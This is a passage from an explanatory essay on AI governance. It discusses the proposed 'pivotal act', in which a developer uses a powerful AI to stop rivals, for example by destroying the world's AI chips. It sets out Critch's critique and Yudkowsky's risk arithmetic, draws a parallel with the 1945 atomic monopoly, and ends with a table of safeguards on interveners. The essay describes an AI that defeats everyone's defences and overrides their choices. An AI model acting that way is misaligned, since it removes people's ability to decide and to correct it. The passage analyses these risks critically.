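People who work on AI safety have discussed a far more drastic private intervention called a pivotal act, in which one group builds a very powerful AI first and uses it to stop all others from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys the world's AI chips, though he has said he doesn't mean it as an actual plan.

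The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act makes a developer more dangerous. Outsiders who learn of the plan will see the developer as a threat, which gives rivals a reason to race and governments a reason to spy on the project or attack it. Trust inside the company may also suffer, because people ready to impose their will on the world have reason to fear what their colleagues would do with the same power. Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions contribute to the change. For example, a developer could show governments what its model can do and leave them to impose limits.

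A pivotal act also needs an AI that can defeat everyone's defences and will override their choices. Those qualities would be especially dangerous if the developer has made a mistake in training it.

The main reply to Critch is that a shared process may come too late. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe during a two-year negotiation would be 65 per cent, so a pivotal act with a 30 per cent chance of disaster would look safer. If each developer's yearly risk is only 1 per cent, the risk during the negotiation falls to about 10 per cent, and the pivotal act is three times as dangerous.

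The decision therefore rests on estimates that nobody can check, and the group most eager to act would make them. This is an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky's own institute now focuses on an international treaty.

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical parallel. Zaidi and Dafoe describe generals and intellectuals who wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. According to a member of his audience, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in one speech that without such an attack, a far worse war was certain to come eventually. The United States held back, partly because an attack would probably have started a general war and killed millions of people. The war Russell predicted has not happened in more than 75 years. Luck may have helped, so this doesn't prove that waiting is safe, but it does show that the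 fear of acting too late can lead very intelligent people to recommend catastrophic action.

### Safeguards on those who intervene

Different safeguards address different kinds of abuse, and each has a weakness.

| Abuse | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Time limits, after which the measure ends unless the deciders renew it | Deciders may renew it out of habit |
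| The intervener exaggerates the danger | Published evidence | Some evidence would expose informants or help others build the model |
| The intervener judges its own conduct | Review by an independent body that can see secret evidence | A review after an attack can't undo it |
| The intervener is careless because others pay for its mistakes | Compensation, from money deposited beforehand | Money can't replace lives |
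| A leading state uses safety to protect its lead | Shared benefits, and equal limits on its own developers | Sharing the wrong technology could spread the danger |

Published evidence and independent review work best together. An independent review might have settled the dispute over the soil sample from the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan. A state planning to act on secret evidence could submit it to reviewers first and publish as much as possible within a fixed period, which would prevent the state from changing its story later.

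Requiring interveners to compensate the victims of their mistakes makes them more cautious about acting on weak evidence. Suppose that stopping a project costs its owner and customers $10 billion, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the project is dangerous. An intervener that must pay for mistakes can expect to pay $6 billion (60 per cent of $10 billion), so intervening is worthwhile only if a dangerous project would do more than $15 billion of harm. Having to pay would discourage an attack over a minor data leak, but it would hardly restrain a government that fears extinction. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal to hold the money in escrow would at least ensure that the victims got paid.

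Sharing benefits is the best protection against a country using safety as a pretext, because it reduces what that country can gain. If the United States had to give poorer countries access to its permitted models and computing during a halt, it would have less reason to use the halt to defend a commercial lead. The countries receiving access would also have a reason to keep the agreement. They should get supervised use of safe models, but not the weights of dangerous ones.

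All these safeguards depend on someone having enough power to enforce them. A group that had carried out a successful pivotal act could ignore the time limit, dismiss the reviewers and keep the compensation money. This gives governments another reason to prevent any company from reaching such a position, even one whose intentions they trust.
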